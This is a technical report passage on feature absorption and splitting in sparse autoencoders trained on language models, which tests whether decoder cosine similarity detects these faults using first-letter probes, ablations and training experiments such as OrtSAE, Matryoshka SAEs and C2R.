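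Separate firing is weak evidence on its own, because four in five unrelated pairs also fire separately. Combined with a high decoder cosine, it is consistent with siblings from a split, duplicates that fire on different inputs, or different values of one variable. To look for siblings, Zhang and Wang gave a language model examples of text that activates each latent, without telling it which pairs had high cosines. The model judged every pair twice. In both passes, it described 15.8 per cent of the high-cosine, separately firing pairs as distinct subclasses of a common parent. For 51.4 per cent, it found too little evidence to judge in at least one pass.

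In the subset with matched controls, the rate was 13.3 per cent for close pairs and 3.3 per cent for distant ones. These percentages are consistent with 30 pairs in each group, which would mean four close pairs and one distant pair. The difference is in the expected direction but is not enough to estimate how common siblings are.

One pair that passed is hard to categorize. In a 4,096-latent SAE for Pythia 160M, one latent fires on "they" and another on "he" and "she". Their decoder cosine is 0.76, and the two never fired together in the new sample. They could be siblings that split from a latent for third-person pronouns, or two values of a variable for grammatical number. With only two values, the distinction hardly matters, because the latents carry different information either way and should not be merged.

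When there are more values, the whole group of latents is more informative than any one pair. Latents for the values of an ordered variable should form a chain, each close to its neighbours and further from the rest, whereas siblings need not have any order. If the values have labels, a researcher can plot each latent's activation against them. Bhalla and colleagues did this with calendar years in Llama 3.1 8B and found latents that fire smoothly over a limited range. Some latents followed the decade and others fired every ten years, according to the last digit, so the family did not form a single chain.

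Without labels, Bhalla and colleagues look for groups with an Ising model, which physicists use to describe interacting magnets. Let $s_i$ be 1 if latent $i$ fires and -1 if it doesn't. The model gives each combination of firing latents a probability

$$p(s)\propto\exp\Big(\sum_{i<j}J_{ij}\,s_i s_j+\sum_i h_i s_i\Big)$$

The term $h_i$ accounts for how often latent $i$ fires overall, and the coupling $J_{ij}$ measures how strongly $i$ and $j$ tend to fire together or exclude each other after accounting for all the other latents. Couplings should be positive between latents that jointly describe a feature on every input, and strongly negative between latents that each cover their own section of it. Strong couplings of either sign therefore indicate a group, and this method separated the nine test latents about as well as measuring how often they fired together.

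In a larger search, it recovered groups for temperature, colour and political bias, and also found an unexpected one for uncertainty in scientific measurements. Bhalla and colleagues nevertheless call such grouping a workaround. The SAEs they tested mostly used many overlapping latents for each variable, which produces a mixture of positive and negative couplings. Latents that respond to several variables make the groups even less distinct.

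Absorption is the hardest fault to classify. Zhang and Wang associate it with the nested pattern, in which one latent fires mostly where the other does. That pattern fits both partial absorption and a general and a specific latent that are each firing correctly. Full absorption falls into the separate group with the siblings, and telling them apart requires knowing where the general latent should have fired.

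## Labelled tasks and ablation: absorption that the cosine test misses

For most features, nobody knows every input on which a general latent should fire. Spelling is an exception, since anyone can check whether a word starts with S. Chanin and colleagues used spelling to build the main test for absorption in real language models. Most of the absorbing latents they found have such small cosines with the general direction that a search of decoder angles would be very unlikely to flag them.

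### The first-letter task

The task uses single tokens made of English letters, with or without a leading space. Chanin and colleagues gave Gemma 2 2B a few worked examples, such as "tartan has the first letter: T", followed by the same phrase with a new word. If the new word was "dog", the correct next token was "D". The model does this well for tokens of every length.

They then recorded the model's activations at the word's position and trained a linear probe for each letter. A linear probe is a classifier that scores an activation by its dot product with a learned direction $p$. The probe direction for "starts with S" serves as a reference for the general feature, and this reference doesn't depend on any SAE.

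A probe shows that the activations contain the information, but not that the model uses it. Ablation tests this. The researchers inserted the SAE into the model and added back its reconstruction error, so that the model's output stayed the same. They then set one latent's activation to zero and measured the change in

$$m = g_y - \frac{1}{25}\sum_{l\neq y} g_l$$

where $g_y$ is the model's score for the correct letter and the sum covers the other 25 letters. If $m$ drops sharply, the latent was carrying information that the model needed to name the letter.

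For most letters, one or two latents stood out as closely aligned with the probe. None of the public Gemma Scope SAEs had a latent that classified first letters as well as the probes did. In SAEs with a low L0, the best latents were usually right when they fired but missed many words. In those with a high L0, they caught most words but also fired on many wrong ones.

### The word "short"

The "short" example from the start of the report comes from a layer 3 SAE with about 16,000 latents and an L0 of 59. The "starts with S" latent, number 6510, does not fire on "short", although the probe classifies the word correctly and the model can spell it. Latent 1085, which responds to "short", "SHORT" and other variants, fires instead.

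Latent 1085's cosine with the probe direction is 0.12, about a fifth of latent 6510's, but latent 1085 fires about five times as strongly. A latent's contribution along the probe direction is its activation times this cosine, so latent 1085 supplies about as much of "starts with S" on this word as latent 6510 does on others.

The ablation results agree. Removing latent 1085 had an effect of more than 6 on the model's preference for the correct letter, while the effects of all other latents were well below 0.5. On its own, this result has another possible explanation, which is that the model no longer knew which word it was spelling. Chanin and colleagues therefore projected the probe direction out of the latent's decoder,

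$$d' = d - (d\cdot p)\,p$$

and repeated the ablation. The latent no longer had a significant effect. With a cosine of 0.12, $d'$ keeps 99.3 per cent of the original length, so the latent's influence on spelling comes almost entirely from a component that makes up 1.4 per cent of its squared length.

The 0.12 is latent 1085's cosine with the probe, whereas the cosine test compares two latents. The cosine between latents 1085 and 6510 could be even lower. Latent 6510 has a cosine of about 0.6 with the probe, so if the two latents share only the probe direction, their cosine is $0.6 \times 0.12 = 0.07$. If latent 1085 has instead absorbed everything that latent 6510 writes, it needs a fifth as much of that direction per unit of activation, which gives a cosine of 0.20. This second estimate also matches the probe cosine, since $0.20 \times 0.6 = 0.12$.

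Both values are far below the 0.71 of the toy models, where parent and child were equally strong. A cosine of 0.07 is no higher than a typical latent would have with its nearest neighbour if all the directions were random. A cosine of 0.20 is above chance, but even loosely related latents can reach 0.3, as with the "make sure" latent in GPT-2. A threshold low enough to flag "short" would therefore also flag many pairs with nothing wrong.

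### From one word to a rate

Chanin and colleagues turned this case study into a measure of how often absorption happens:

1. For each letter, find the main latents. There is usually one, or several if the letter has split.
2. Collect the tokens that the probe classifies correctly but on which all the main latents are silent. If a letter has more than 200, take a random sample of 200.
3. On each of these tokens, estimate the effect of ablating every active latent. To save time, the researchers used integrated gradients, which approximates an ablation by adding up gradients along a path between two activations.
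4. Count the token as absorbed if the latent with the largest harmful effect has a cosine above 0.025 with the probe, and if its effect is at least 1.0 larger than the next latent's.
5. Divide the number of absorbed tokens by the number that the probe classifies correctly.

The researchers chose the thresholds by inspecting examples. They report that any gap between 0.5 and 3.0 would work about as well as 1.0, and that nearly any cosine threshold between 0 and 0.05 would also work. Most of the absorbing latents they detected had a cosine of 0.05 to 0.15 with the probe.

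Random directions often pass the cosine threshold of 0.025. Random cosines in Gemma 2 2B have a standard deviation of 0.021, so the threshold is only 1.2 standard deviations above zero, and 11.5 per cent of random directions exceed it. If 59 latents with random directions were active on a token, about seven would pass. Most of the selection therefore has to come from the ablation gap, and Chanin and colleagues describe the cosine threshold mainly as a quick way to avoid unnecessary ablations. By the same calculation, about one random direction in 120 would reach 0.05, but fewer than one in 100 million would reach the "short" latent's cosine of 0.12.

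The rate could include some false positives because it omits the projection test that settled the case of "short". A latent for a particular word could have a dominant effect because the model needs to know the word to spell it, and the latent could pass the cosine threshold by chance.

Chanin and colleagues nevertheless think the rate is probably too low. It misses cases in which several latents share the absorbed direction, because the top latent may then lead by less than 1.0, and cases of partial absorption, where the main latent still fires weakly. The method also works only up to layer 17 of Gemma 2 2B. At around layer 18, attention heads copy the first letter from the word to the position where the model gives its answer, so ablations at the word in later layers have almost no effect, whether or not the SAE has absorbed the feature.

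### Replacing ablation with projection

Karvonen, Rager and colleagues (2025), in *SAEBench*, a suite of eight tests for SAEs, changed the measure so that it would work at every layer. Manual inspection had also shown them that in some SAEs most cases involve partial absorption, several absorbing latents, or both. Their version drops the ablation and asks how much of the probe direction comes from the wrong latents. For a token that the probe classifies correctly, let $M$ be the main latents and $A$ the other latents that write a positive amount along $p$. The score is

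$$\frac{\sum_{i\in A} f_i\,(d_i\cdot p)}{\sum_{i\in A} f_i\,(d_i\cdot p)+\sum_{i\in M} f_i\,(d_i\cdot p)}$$

If the main latents supply one unit of the probe direction and other latents supply three, the score is 0.75. It is zero if the main latents supply as much of that direction as the model's activation contains. The overall score is the average over all tokens the probe classifies correctly.

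Without ablation, the score depends much more on small cosines with the probe. The settings that Karvonen and colleagues list impose no minimum cosine and no limit on the number of absorbing latents, so chance alone could contribute a lot. Suppose that 58 latents with random directions each fire as strongly as a main latent with a probe cosine of 0.6. About half of them will have a positive cosine with the probe, and together these supply about 0.48 units for every 0.6 from the main latent. The score would be about 45 per cent on any token where the main latent falls short of the full amount, even though no latent absorbed anything. Real latents don't have random directions or fire equally strongly, so this example only shows how large the problem could be.

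*Subspace-Aware Sparse Autoencoders for Effective Mechanistic Interpretability* (2026) gives a later, stricter version of the rule, which counts at most three absorbing latents per token, each with a probe cosine of at least 0.1. It separately reports full absorption, which requires that the main latents are inactive and that one other latent has a probe cosine of at least 0.025 and supplies at least 40 per cent of the probe direction in the model's activation.

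In Gemma 2 2B, a minimum cosine of 0.1 would remove nearly all chance matches, but it would also exclude many of the absorbing latents that Chanin and colleagues found between 0.05 and 0.15. The same thresholds admit many more chance matches in GPT-2 small, which has only 768 dimensions. About one random direction in 360 has a cosine above 0.1 with the probe, and about one in four exceeds 0.025. Absorption scores are therefore hard to compare across models, even with identical thresholds.

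The absorption score has also had less scrutiny than others in the suite. *Are Sparse Autoencoder Benchmarks Reliable?* examined six SAEBench measures and advised against using two of them, but it left out absorption because that score diagnoses one particular fault rather than measuring general quality.

### How common absorption is

Chanin and colleagues found absorption in every SAE they tested, including SAEs for Llama 3.2 1B and Qwen2 0.5B. Absorption was more common in wider SAEs and in those with a lower L0, and showed no obvious pattern across layers. Karvonen and colleagues found the same two trends with their projection score in a collection of more than 200 SAEs, although width made little difference to absorption in Matryoshka SAEs.

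Zhang and colleagues report absorption rates for 36 SAEs trained on Gemma activations, counting absorption only when one latent supplies at least 40 per cent of the probe direction. Averaged over the 26 letters, TopK SAEs with about 65,000 latents absorbed 22 to 32 per cent of tokens at an L0 of 20 to 40. No TopK SAE with an L0 of 160 or more exceeded 2.4 per cent, and no ReLU SAE exceeded 7.8 per cent.

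The table shows five of these SAEs in more detail. Its absorption rates pool all tokens, so common letters count more than in the averages above. A "child" here is any latent outside the main group for which at least half the tokens it fires on start with the letter.

| SAE | L0 | Tokens absorbed | Main latent fires when a child fires | F1 of main latent |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| TopK, 4,000 latents | 40 | 4% | 65% | 0.68 |
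| TopK, 65,000 latents | 40 | 41% | 41% | 0.39 |
| TopK, 65,000 latents | 160 | 3% | 91% | 0.55 |
| TopK, 65,000 latents | 640 | 0% | 99% | 0.19 |
| ReLU, 65,000 latents | 187 | 12% | 65% | 0.59 |

A low absorption rate doesn't mean the SAE has a good latent for the letter. At an L0 of 640, absorption disappears, but the main latent fires on at least half of the tokens for about nine letters. In ReLU SAEs with an L0 below about 50, the main latents fire on only 9 to 70 per cent of the letter's tokens, and no other latent supplies the missing direction. The rule therefore detects little absorption, even though these SAEs barely represent the letter.

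Zhang and colleagues also measured absorption without using decoder directions. They counted a token as absorbed if a child latent fired on it and no main latent did. Across the TopK SAEs, the share of tokens absorbed correlated at 0.975 with the probe-based rate. The correlation rose to 0.993 when they also chose the main latents from activations instead of the probe. A researcher who has labels for the general feature can therefore rank SAEs by absorption from firing patterns alone.

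### What the absorbing latents look like

Many real cases of absorption do not involve a strict hierarchy. In the table's TopK SAE with 4,000 latents, the main latent for S misses 682 test tokens. Other latents absorb 486 of these, and latent 2108 alone accounts for 306. It detects the letters "st" anywhere in a token, so it fires on "RestController" and "isStatic" as well as "stasis" and "STOR". Only 56 per cent of the tokens it fires on start with S.

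Latent 2108 has a cosine of 0.476 with the probe, four times that of the "short" latent, so it adds some of the "starts with S" direction on tokens that don't start with S nearly half of the time it fires. The toy model in which the child sometimes fired alone had the same side effect, but in only 5 per cent of cases.

The same pattern appears in the six TopK SAEs with the most absorption, where about half of the tokens that activate an absorbing latent start with a different letter. Zhang and colleagues conclude that absorption is an overlap between two concepts, neither of which contains the other. Part of their evidence is that none of 7,067 absorbing latents fires only where its main latent does, but this is weak evidence because they identified absorbing latents by finding tokens on which the main latent did not fire. The share of tokens that start with other letters is better evidence.

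A letter can also have many absorbing latents. The TopK SAE with 65,000 latents and an L0 of 40 has about 79 per letter, and it takes 26 of them to account for half of the absorbed tokens. Most respond to a word or word stem, often together with its translations, such as "home", "hogar" and "zuhause". A cosine search that found a few of these latents would still give little idea of how much the main latent misses.

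Comparing encoders would not help much either. In the four-feature toy model, full absorption gave the two latents opposed encoders, with a cosine of -0.71. Zhang and colleagues found that the encoders of main latents and their children are nearly perpendicular. In their TopK SAEs, when only a child fires, the main latent usually still detects the letter but is outranked by other latents. With 20 active latents per token, its score was positive on 85 to 96 per cent of these tokens but not among the 20 highest.

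Some misses are not caused by absorption. The main latent for B misses many Indonesian verbs that start with "ber-". Another latent had absorbed only one of the 84 such verbs that the probe classified correctly. Gemma seems to represent the first letter of these words weakly, so there is less for any latent to detect.

### Telling a split from absorption

Step 1 of the absorption measure requires the main latents for each letter, and a letter may have more than one. Chanin and colleagues find them with a sparse probe, a linear classifier that may use only $k$ latents. They increase $k$ by one at a time and count the added latent as part of a split if it improves the F1 score by more than 0.03.

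For example, the split between lower-case and capital L mentioned at the start of the report comes from a layer 0 SAE with about 16,000 latents and an L0 of 105. Latent 7112 covers the lower-case tokens and latent 7657 covers the capitals. A classifier that uses only one of these latents misses many of the tokens. Adding the other raises F1 by about 0.08, and each latent after that adds less than 0.01. For the letter N, no added latent makes a noticeable difference, so N has not split. The researchers say any threshold between 0.01 and 0.05 would separate such cases well. They found more splitting in SAEs with a lower L0.

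This test checks whether a second latent covers a substantial part of the general feature that the first one misses. It doesn't use the angle between the two decoders. Most absorbing latents cover too little to pass. Suppose a main latent has a precision of 0.90 and a recall of 0.74, which gives an F1 of 0.81. If precision stays the same, recall has to rise to about 0.79 to increase F1 by 0.03. A new latent would have to fire on about another 5 per cent of all the words that start with the letter, and a latent for one word and its variants can't cover that many.

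The boundary between the two faults therefore depends on size. Latent 2108 absorbs roughly a tenth of the S tokens in its test set. That would be enough to count as part of a split if the latent were precise, but it fires on too many words that start with other letters. A latent that fired only on words starting with "st" might well count as part of a split, although it would leave the same gap in the main latent's coverage.

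The threshold for splitting affects the measured absorption rate because a token counts as absorbed only if all the main latents are inactive. A lower threshold would add latents to the main group and so reduce the measured rate without any change to the SAE.

### Searching without labels

First letters are easy to label, but a researcher checking a deception latent for absorption has no ready source of correct labels. One proposed way to find absorption without labels is to search for two latents that have similar effects on the model but never fire on the same token. The "starts with S" and "short" latents are an example, since both indicate that a word starts with S and only one fires at a time.

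The search ablates each latent in one dictionary and records how the activations of all the latents in a second dictionary change. The second dictionary can come from a slightly later layer, or from the same layer with a different seed. Suppose the second dictionary has separate latents for "short" and "starts with S". Ablating the absorbing latent in the first dictionary then lowers both, while ablating the general latent lowers only "starts with S". The general latent's effects are a subset of the absorbing latent's, which also shows which latent absorbed the other.

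The search gives each latent a vector of effects, with one entry per latent in the second dictionary, and compares these vectors by cosine similarity. Unlike the causal similarity of Suvorikova and colleagues, this comparison can give a high score to latents that never fire together.

The proposal's weakness is that the second dictionary may have absorbed the feature in the same way. Its "starts with S" latent then does not fire on "short". Ablating the absorbing latent changes only the second dictionary's "short" latent, and ablating the general latent changes only its "starts with S" latent, so the two vectors of changes do not overlap. This weakness is serious because every SAE faces the same pressure towards absorption.

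Even with an ideal second dictionary, the search may have the same weakness as the decoder test. If the second dictionary's latents respond in proportion to perpendicular features, the cosine between the two vectors of effects is $c/\sqrt{1+c^2}$, the same as the decoder cosine in the absorption model, so the "short" latent would score about 0.2 on both. The search could do better only if the second dictionary's latents, or the layers in between, respond more strongly to the shared direction than to the rest.

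A trial on Gemma 2 2B with two Gemma Scope dictionaries did not work well. The scores did not form separate high and low groups, and pairs that looked like absorption appeared at both ends of the range. Some high-scoring pairs seemed unrelated. Others did fire together once someone wrote a suitable prompt, as latents for "starts with E" and for animals like elephants would on the word "elephant". Latents for two different tokens can also cause false alarms. For example, latents for "Barack" and "Obama" can never fire on the same token, but they may well have similar effects.

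### Effects between layers

Ablation has also shown that decoder cosine is a poor guide to which latents influence one another across layers. In *Where Decoder Cosine Similarity Fails for SAE Feature Flow Discovery*, Droste, Adriano and colleagues (2026) studied how layer 8 of Pythia 160M changes the model's activations. They trained one SAE on the activations before the layer, one on the output of the layer's feedforward part, and one on the activations after the layer. They looked for triples in which a "state" latent from before the layer and an "update" latent from the feedforward output together predict a "target" latent after the layer.

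To test a triple, they took the tokens on which the state latent and the update latent both fire, removed the update latent's contribution and measured how much the target latent's activation fell. Of 262,735 triples, 38,125 had a strong effect, defined as a change of at least two of the target latent's standard deviations.

In 88.0 per cent of these strong triples, the target latent had a decoder cosine below 0.7 with both the state latent and the update latent. In 62.1 per cent, both cosines were below 0.4. A search for high cosines would therefore have missed most of the strong effects. A high cosine was still informative, since 70.2 per cent of triples whose update and target latents had a cosine of at least 0.7 had a strong effect, compared with 14.5 per cent of all triples.

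Droste and colleagues found a weaker result for layers 21 and 22 of Gemma 3 4B, where they tested only the 30,000 highest-ranked triples. Both cosines were below 0.7 in 53.6 per cent of the strong triples and below 0.4 in 18.9 per cent. They left out most of the candidates, so the true shares for that model could be quite different.

The definition of a strong effect may also include small effects on rare latents. If the standard deviation is computed over all tokens, as the formula suggests, a target latent that fires with strength 5 on one token in 10,000 has a standard deviation of 0.05. A fall of 0.1, or 2 per cent of its activation when it fires, would then count as strong.

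These percentages describe causal effects between layers, so they don't measure how often the cosine test misses redundant latents. An update latent can activate a target latent with a quite different meaning, because the target's encoder responds to the existing activation combined with what the layer adds. Two latents in the same dictionary can also be exact duplicates without either affecting the other. The result is a reason not to use decoder cosine to trace a computation through the model, but it isn't direct evidence about whether two latents with a cosine of 0.9 in one SAE represent the same feature.

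## Training experiments: does lower decoder similarity mean fewer faults?

Most of the evidence so far comes from finished dictionaries, where researchers can only check whether high cosines and faults occur together. Training experiments change the decoder angles and then measure the faults separately. If decoder cosine similarity tracks absorption and splitting, training that lowers it should also lower their scores on the first-letter task.

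How the training lowers the similarity also matters. A method that penalizes cosine similarity in its loss might lower the similarity without fixing the fault. If cosine similarity and absorption both fall under a method whose loss doesn't refer to angles, that is better evidence that the two are connected.

These experiments usually report the average maximum cosine, which is each latent's cosine with its nearest neighbour, averaged over the dictionary. Most of the SAEs below have 65,536 latents and were trained on Gemma 2 2B. For that many random directions in the model's 2,304 dimensions, the average maximum cosine would be about 0.09.

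### Penalising the angle

One reason to want perpendicular directions is that there are infinitely many ways to break up an activation. *Evaluating and Designing Sparse Autoencoders by Approximating Quasi-Orthogonality* (2025) relays an earlier argument that an SAE whose directions are far from perpendicular may therefore miss the true features. Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues (2025), in *OrtSAE*, turn this into a training penalty. At each step they shuffle the latents into $K$ equal chunks $C_1,\dots,C_K$ and add this term to the loss of a BatchTopK SAE, with a coefficient of 0.25:

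$$L_{orth}=\frac{1}{K}\sum_{k=1}^{K}\frac{1}{|C_k|}\sum_{i\in C_k}\Big(\max_{j\in C_k,\,j\neq i}\cos(d_i,d_j)\Big)^2$$

Squaring concentrates the penalty on the most similar pairs, since a cosine of 0.7 is penalized 49 times as much as one of 0.1. The maximum is taken over signed cosines, so the penalty does not apply to pairs of latents that point in opposite directions.

Splitting the latents into chunks reduces the computation. Comparing all pairs among 65,536 latents would take more than four billion cosines per step. Chunks of 8,192 need an eighth of that, and if the chunk size stays fixed, the number of cosines grows in proportion to the width instead of its square. Because the latents are reshuffled, any two share a chunk on about one step in eight, or roughly 30,000 times over a run of 500 million tokens. A version that applies the penalty only every fifth step took 11 per cent longer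 to train than an ordinary BatchTopK SAE.

The table gives the results for layer 20 of Gemma 2 2B at an L0 of 70. The meta-SAE column shows how much of the variance in the decoder directions a second SAE can rebuild from shared parts. Korznikov and colleagues use this to measure composition.

| SAE | Average maximum cosine | Explained by meta-SAE | Absorption | Activation variance explained |
|---|---|---|---|---|
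| ReLU | 0.549 | 0.527 | 0.371 | 0.784 |
| BatchTopK | 0.354 | 0.490 | 0.220 | 0.843 |
| Matryoshka | 0.148 | 0.349 | 0.015 | 0.811 |
| OrtSAE | 0.112 | 0.340 | 0.095 | 0.836 |

Compared with BatchTopK, OrtSAE's penalty cut the average maximum cosine by 68 per cent and absorption by 57 per cent, with almost no loss of reconstruction quality. The pattern was the same in Llama 3 8B, so lowering the similarity does seem to help. But OrtSAE has a lower cosine than the Matryoshka SAE and about six times as much absorption (about three times as much in Llama), so choosing between the two by decoder cosine would favour the one with more absorption.

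Varying the number of chunks provides another check, because with more chunks each latent is compared with fewer others and the penalty is weaker. Going from 4 chunks to 64 raised the average maximum cosine from about 0.10 to 0.20 and absorption from about 0.15 to 0.20. The absolute levels are puzzling, though. In the main experiment, at the same layer and L0, absorption fell by 0.17, or 65 per cent, which implies a level of about 0.09 with 8 chunks, lower than the 0.15 found with 4. The direction of the trend is therefore more informative than its size.

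The penalty can reduce absorption by discouraging the "short" latent from writing the "starts with S" direction. If "short" stops writing it, the general latent has to fire or the reconstruction gets worse. However, the cosine between those two latents in Gemma was probably between 0.07 and 0.20, and the penalty applies only to a latent's closest neighbour in its chunk. It would therefore affect such a pair only after separating closer ones. At 0.07 it is unlikely ever to affect the pair, because even a random direction typically has a closer neighbour than that among 8,192 others.

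Korznikov and colleagues also show single latents that decompose into several OrtSAE latents. The decoder direction of a BatchTopK latent that fires only on "Queen" is nearly a sum of the directions of two OrtSAE latents, one for the word and one for royal titles. A "jaw" latent decomposes into latents for the word, the mouth and the letters "aw". These look like cases of repaired absorption or composition, but a sum of decoder directions doesn't establish that the royal-titles latent fires on "Queen".

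The claim that OrtSAE finds 9 per cent more distinct features has a similar weakness. A latent counts as distinct if its cosine with every BatchTopK latent is below 0.2, and a random direction would normally pass that test. A penalty that pushed latents slightly away from their proper directions could also raise the count.

### Other orthogonality penalties

Which faults a penalty can prevent depends on how it is calculated. *Superposition Without Interference?* (2026) penalises the sum of the squared dot products of all pairs of decoder directions. When the directions have unit length, this sum has the same weakness as the averages over all pairs described earlier. Several exact copies of a set of perpendicular directions give it its lowest possible value. The nearest-neighbour penalty in OrtSAE would take its highest possible value for those copies.

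*Incorporating Hierarchical Semantics in Sparse Autoencoder Architectures* (2025) instead pushes the encoder of each top-level latent to be perpendicular to the decoders of the others. The aim is to prevent duplicates, such as several latents for "dog", and the paper reports that the penalty also leaves far fewer latents unused. It would do nothing about absorption in the four-feature toy model. There, the general latent has encoder $g_0-\delta g_1$ and the specific latent has decoder $g_1+\delta g_0$, so

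$$(g_0-\delta g_1)\cdot(g_1+\delta g_0)=\delta-\delta=0$$

The other encoder-decoder pair is perpendicular too, so the penalty is zero whether absorption is absent, partial or complete.

### Matryoshka SAEs

A Matryoshka SAE nests small dictionaries inside a large one and asks each to rebuild the activation on its own. If $\mathcal{M}$ is the list of nested sizes, the main loss is

$$\sum_{m\in\mathcal{M}}\Big\lVert x-b_{dec}-\sum_{i=1}^{m}f_i(x)\,d_i\Big\rVert^2$$

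*Learning Multi-Level Features with Matryoshka Sparse Autoencoders* uses nested dictionary sizes of 2,048, 6,144, 14,336, 30,720 and 65,536 in its Gemma experiments. The loss has no explicit term for the angles between decoder vectors.

Suppose that "starts with S" is among the first 2,048 latents and "short" is in the last group. Four of the five reconstructions of the word "short" exclude the "short" latent, so all four would be worse if the "starts with S" latent didn't fire. In the fifth, the "starts with S" latent has already added its direction, so the "short" latent is most useful if it adds only what is missing, which doesn't include "starts with S". The decoder cosine between the two latents is therefore lower because the general latent fires where it should.

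At an L0 of 40, absorption was 0.05, compared with 0.49 for BatchTopK, and each letter needed one latent on average instead of three. The average maximum cosine was also much lower, and a meta-SAE explained 42 per cent of the variance in the decoder directions instead of 55 per cent. Reconstruction fell slightly, from 72 to 70 per cent of the variance, and training took about 50 per cent longer. This is the best evidence for decoder similarity as an indicator, because absorption and decoder similarity both fell although neither was a training target.

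Variations on the design support the explanation. The loss does not discourage absorption between latents in the same group, since they appear in all the same reconstructions. Using three groups instead of five increased absorption, while using ten slightly reduced it but harmed the model's predictions and the latents' interpretability. Giving the small dictionaries less weight in the loss also increased absorption.

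Nesting can cause a different fault, "feature hedging", described in earlier work that Korznikov and colleagues cite. A narrow inner dictionary merges correlated features because it has too few latents to separate them. In the toy models with too few latents, this kind of mixing could leave every decoder cosine at zero.

### C2R

Jin and colleagues locate the cause of both splitting and absorption in the way SAEs enforce sparsity one input at a time, with nothing to keep a feature in the same latent from one input to the next. Their method, cross-sample consistency regularisation (C2R), uses activations from a whole batch. Let $F_i$ be the list of latent $i$'s activations over the batch and $j(i)$ its nearest neighbour by decoder cosine. The added loss is

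$$\frac{1}{m}\sum_{i=1}^{m}\max\big(0,\cos(d_i,d_{j(i)})\big)^2\,\big(\lVert F_i\rVert+\lVert F_{j(i)}\rVert\big)$$

Penalising the lengths $\lVert F_i\rVert$ favours putting a feature in one latent. If a feature has strength 1 on two inputs, a single latent that fires on both has length $\sqrt{2} \approx 1.41$, while two latents that each fire on one input have a total length of 2. An L1 penalty would be 2 in either case.

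The squared cosine restricts the penalty to latents that already look redundant, but training can also reduce the loss by turning the two directions apart. Jin and colleagues acknowledge this effect and call it implicit orthogonality. C2R is therefore partly an angle penalty, weighted towards latents that fire often and strongly. Jin and colleagues argue that OrtSAE's uniform penalty can push rare latents away from valid directions before they settle. In their tests, 4.6 per cent of OrtSAE's latents were dead, compared with 0.9 per cent for C2R and 0.1 per cent for BatchTopK, which fits that argument.

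Each design was trained from five seeds on layer 12 of Gemma 2 2B, at an L0 of 100. The ranges are 95 per cent confidence intervals.

| SAE | Average maximum cosine | Absorption | Latents per letter |
|---|---|---|---|
| BatchTopK | 0.333 | 0.191 ± 0.024 | 1.10 |
| Matryoshka | 0.187 | 0.036 ± 0.007 | 1.07 |
| OrtSAE | 0.104 | 0.082 ± 0.020 | 1.06 |
| C2R | 0.099 | 0.066 ± 0.019 | 1.04 |

The Matryoshka SAE again has the least absorption but not the lowest cosine. The intervals for OrtSAE and C2R overlap, so the difference could be due to chance. The splitting scores have little room to improve, because with 26 letters a score of 1.04 means one extra latent across the alphabet and 1.10 means two or three.

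Jin and colleagues also varied the strength of the C2R penalty and removed parts of it. The last column of the next table compares next-token predictions before and after the SAE's reconstruction replaces the model's activations, with 1 meaning no change.

| Version of C2R | Average maximum cosine | Absorption | Latents per letter | Predictions preserved |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No penalty | 0.332 | 0.199 | 1.12 | 0.960 |
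| Strength 0.5 | 0.214 | 0.173 | 1.04 | 0.964 |
| Strength 1 | 0.168 | 0.135 | 1.12 | 0.963 |
| Strength 5 | 0.099 | 0.059 | 1.08 | 0.963 |
| Strength 10 | 0.078 | 0.043 | 1.04 | 0.952 |
| All pairs, not only nearest neighbours | 0.566 | 0.026 | 1.15 | 0.944 |
| No cosine weighting | 0.433 | 0.052 | 1.19 | 0.844 |

Cosine similarity and absorption both fall as the penalty gets stronger, but not in proportion. When cosine similarity first fell, from 0.332 to 0.214, absorption dropped by only 0.026, which is close to the variation between seeds. When cosine similarity fell again by about the same amount, absorption dropped by 0.114. We would expect this if most of the closest pairs are not absorbing ones, and training separates the absorbing pairs only after the others.

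The last two rows show most clearly that absorption can fall without lower cosines. When the penalty covered all pairs, absorption fell by 87 per cent while the average maximum cosine rose by 70 per cent. Without the cosine weighting, the loss puts no pressure on angles, yet absorption still fell by about three-quarters. Neither is a good SAE, since both damage the model's predictions, but they separate the two parts of C2R and suggest that the pressure to keep a feature in one latent can reduce absorption by itself.

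### One kind of redundancy or two

Jin and colleagues treat splitting and absorption as one kind of redundancy, governed by $\alpha$, the share of a general latent's activation that a specific latent takes over. Partial absorption has $\alpha$ below 1, while full absorption and splitting both have $\alpha = 1$. This fits Dorrell's view of absorption as a split with a "none of the others" category.

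This is a good account of why training produces both faults, but $\alpha$ doesn't account for how many inputs the specific latent covers. On the lost inputs, $\alpha$ is 1 whether a base64 latent loses all the digits to a new latent or a "starts with S" latent loses only the word "short". A researcher can relabel the first latent "base64 letters", but the second has a hidden gap, so the two faults need different checks even if they have the same cause.

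C2R's own mathematics depends on that missing quantity. Let $A$ be the general feature's total squared strength on inputs where the specific feature is absent, and $B$ the specific feature's total squared strength. Working through the derivative in the paper, the combined length $\lVert F_1\rVert+\lVert F_2\rVert$ is smallest at

$$\alpha^*=\frac{1}{1+\sqrt{A/B}}$$

and full absorption costs more than none only if $A$ is greater than $B$. For one word out of thousands, $A$ is far larger. The median ratio in the trained SAEs was about 82, which gives $\alpha^*=0.10$, so this part of the loss would leave a tenth of the activation absorbed and the cosine weighting would have to remove the rest. When a parent divides into two equal halves, $B$ exceeds $A$ as soon as the child's own part is larger than the part it shares with the parent. The same penalty then favours the split.

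Jin and colleagues describe their guarantee as conditional and report that the condition holds for 88.1 per cent of the 4,555 absorption pairs they checked. Because these are absorption pairs, we can infer little about splits from this figure.

If one parameter governed both splitting and absorption, their scores should also move together. In the experiment with different penalty strengths, absorption fell steadily while the number of latents per letter showed no trend. In SAEs for Qwen3 8B, the average maximum cosine fell from 0.268 with BatchTopK to 0.068 with C2R, but all four designs had the same splitting score, 1.12. This is only weak evidence against the single-parameter view, because these SAEs had so little splitting. A better test would use letters or concepts that have split into many latents.

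### Tree SAE and the meaning of a low average

*Tree SAE* (Cao, Nhat and colleagues, 2026) builds the hierarchy into the SAE by arranging the latents in layers and assigning each child latent to a parent in a lower layer. A child can fire only if its parent fires, and each layer has to improve on the reconstruction from the layers before it. During training, it periodically moves dead children to parents that fire often or reconstruct badly.

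The gate rules out full absorption between an assigned parent and child, since the parent can't fail to fire when the child fires. Absorption could still occur if the parent fires only weakly, or if "short" is assigned to a different parent and absorbs "starts with S".

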